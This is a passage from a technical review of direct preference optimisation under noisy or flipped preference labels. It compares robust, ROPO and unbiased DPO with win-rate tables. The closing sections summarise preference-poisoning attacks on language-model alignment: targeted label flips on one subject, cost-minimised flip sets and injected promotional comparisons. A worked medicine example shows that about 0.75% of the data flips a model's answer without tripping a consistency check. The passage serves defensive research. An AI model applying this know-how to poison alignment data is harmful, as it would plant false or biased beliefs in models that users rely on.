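The Bradley-Terry model gives another way to estimate the flip rate, which none of the three methods uses. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C 80% of the time each. Under the model, the score margins add, so people prefer A to C 94% of the time. With 20% flips, the recorded figures are 68%, 68% and 76.5%. No set of scores produces these three figures without flips, and 20% is the only flip rate that fits them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared four reviews for each prompt in all six pairings, so data of this form exist. But each comparison usually has only one recorded choice, so an analyst would have to pool many prompts. Preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model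 would also look like flips.

### Win rates

The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by a larger language model. Liang and colleagues compare each model's summaries with reference summaries, and Wang and colleagues compare each model with its starting version, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The new method is ROPO in the first two rows and unbiased DPO in the others.

| Test | Artificial flips | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | New method |
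|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, summaries | None | 63.0 | 62.4 | 79.0 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 40% | 49.6 | 52.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | None | 72.2 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 40% | 56.1 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 40% | 69.8 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 40% | 58.2 | 68.1 | 73.0 |

Robust DPO hardly helped in Liang and colleagues' test but gained 21 points in Wang and colleagues' test on summaries. Liang and colleagues think their gain was small because the method requires the exact flip rate. The tests also used different models and tuning, and Wang and colleagues searched for the best setting of every method at each noise level.

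Liang and colleagues believe ROPO leads by 16 points without artificial flips because the data already contained errors, but the new pairs that ROPO generates could also explain the lead. They tested the effect of each component on a dialogue data set with 40% flips. The new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, discarding comparisons then raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it to 87.7%. They describe discarding comparisons as the most effective part, but in this test the new loss raised the win rate about twice as much.

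In Wang and colleagues' tests of reward models with Llama-3.2-3B, the backward-corrected loss had an average win rate of 75.7%, barely above the uncorrected loss at 75.5%, while their own loss reached 79.4%. Forward correction has a similar advantage over backward correction on images. They also asked three people to judge responses to 100 prompts for Qwen-3-1.7B with 40% flips. Unbiased DPO had a win rate of 67.6% and ordinary DPO 62.6%. The language-model judge also favored unbiased DPO, but the human sample is small.

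### Flip rates that vary between comparisons

A single flip rate is unlikely here, because annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close or the subject is difficult. As long as every flip rate is below one half, ordinary DPO still learns which answer is preferred, but it weakens some preferences more than others. An 80% preference becomes 77% in an easy subject where 5% of choices flip, and 56% in a hard one where 40% do. Correcting both for an average rate of 20% gives 95% and 60%, so the model learns too strong a preference in the easy subject and too weak a preference in the hard one.

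Wang and colleagues argue that a single value of a is enough if it covers the highest flip rate of any comparison. To test this, they flipped labels more often where a reward model gave the two answers similar scores. With 40% flips on average, unbiased DPO scored 68.0%, robust DPO 63.7% and ordinary DPO 56.4%. The corrected losses had a smaller lead over ordinary DPO than with uniform flips, down from 14.8 to 11.6 points for unbiased DPO and from 9.9 to 7.3 for robust DPO. An average of 40% leaves little room for flip rates to vary while staying below the limit of one half.

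*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) adds a neural network to the DPO loss to estimate the probability that each comparison was flipped. The network uses the comparison's content and the relation between the two answers. As with any T(x), the recorded choices alone cannot determine these probabilities, so the estimates depend on the structural assumptions built into the network.

### Flips on one subject

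*When Human Preferences Flip* lists malicious label changes as one cause of varying flip rates, and other researchers have designed such attacks. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker finds the comparisons on a chosen subject and reverses all or some of them, so that the reward model learns wrong scores for that subject. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) defines the attack as finding the fewest flips that bring the DPO-trained model within a set distance of a model the attacker chooses.

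*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) reduces the number of flips that an existing attack needs, which is possible because different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. If the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the flips affect the model only through the total change they make to those features, so a few flips on pairs of very different answers can replace many on pairs of similar ones. The method finds the smallest set by solving a convex problem. For a network whose features change during training, it uses the initial features as an approximation.

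*Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies an attacker who adds comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. The attacker has a language model rewrite a preferred reply to mention a chosen person or company favourably or unfavourably. A correction for flipped labels does not address this attack, because the poisoned pairs did not start as clean comparisons whose labels were then flipped.

The experiments on robust DPO, ROPO and unbiased DPO do not include flips aimed at one subject. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) is about defending DPO against deliberate flips. The bias formula for the corrected loss can be used to predict the effect of flips aimed at one subject. Suppose 250 of 10,000 comparisons concern one medicine, and each has one accurate answer, which careful annotators would always choose. Chance errors flip 50 of these choices, and an attacker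 then flips more. The last three columns show how strongly a flexible model trained with each loss would prefer the accurate answer.

| Extra flips | Wrong choices | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, rate of 20% | Unbiased DPO, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| 75 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| 150 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

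With every loss, the model switches to the wrong answer at 75 extra flips, or 0.75% of the data, because assuming equal flip rates always leaves the threshold at 50%. Correction therefore doesn't change the number of flips the attack needs, but it makes the model more certain of the wrong answer once the attack succeeds. At a = 0.8, about 28 flips take the model from certainty in the accurate answer to certainty in the wrong one. At 150 extra flips, ROPO's filter would probably discard the 50 remaining correct choices, just as a loss-based filter would with the portable X-rays.

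At that point, the recorded choices look the same as those from an untouched subject on which people prefer the other answer. The score differences among three answers would still add up after correcting for 20% flips, so the Bradley-Terry check would find nothing wrong. Developers could check answers about a medicine against a reference work, but on a matter of taste they would have to collect new choices from annotators whom the attacker cannot influence.
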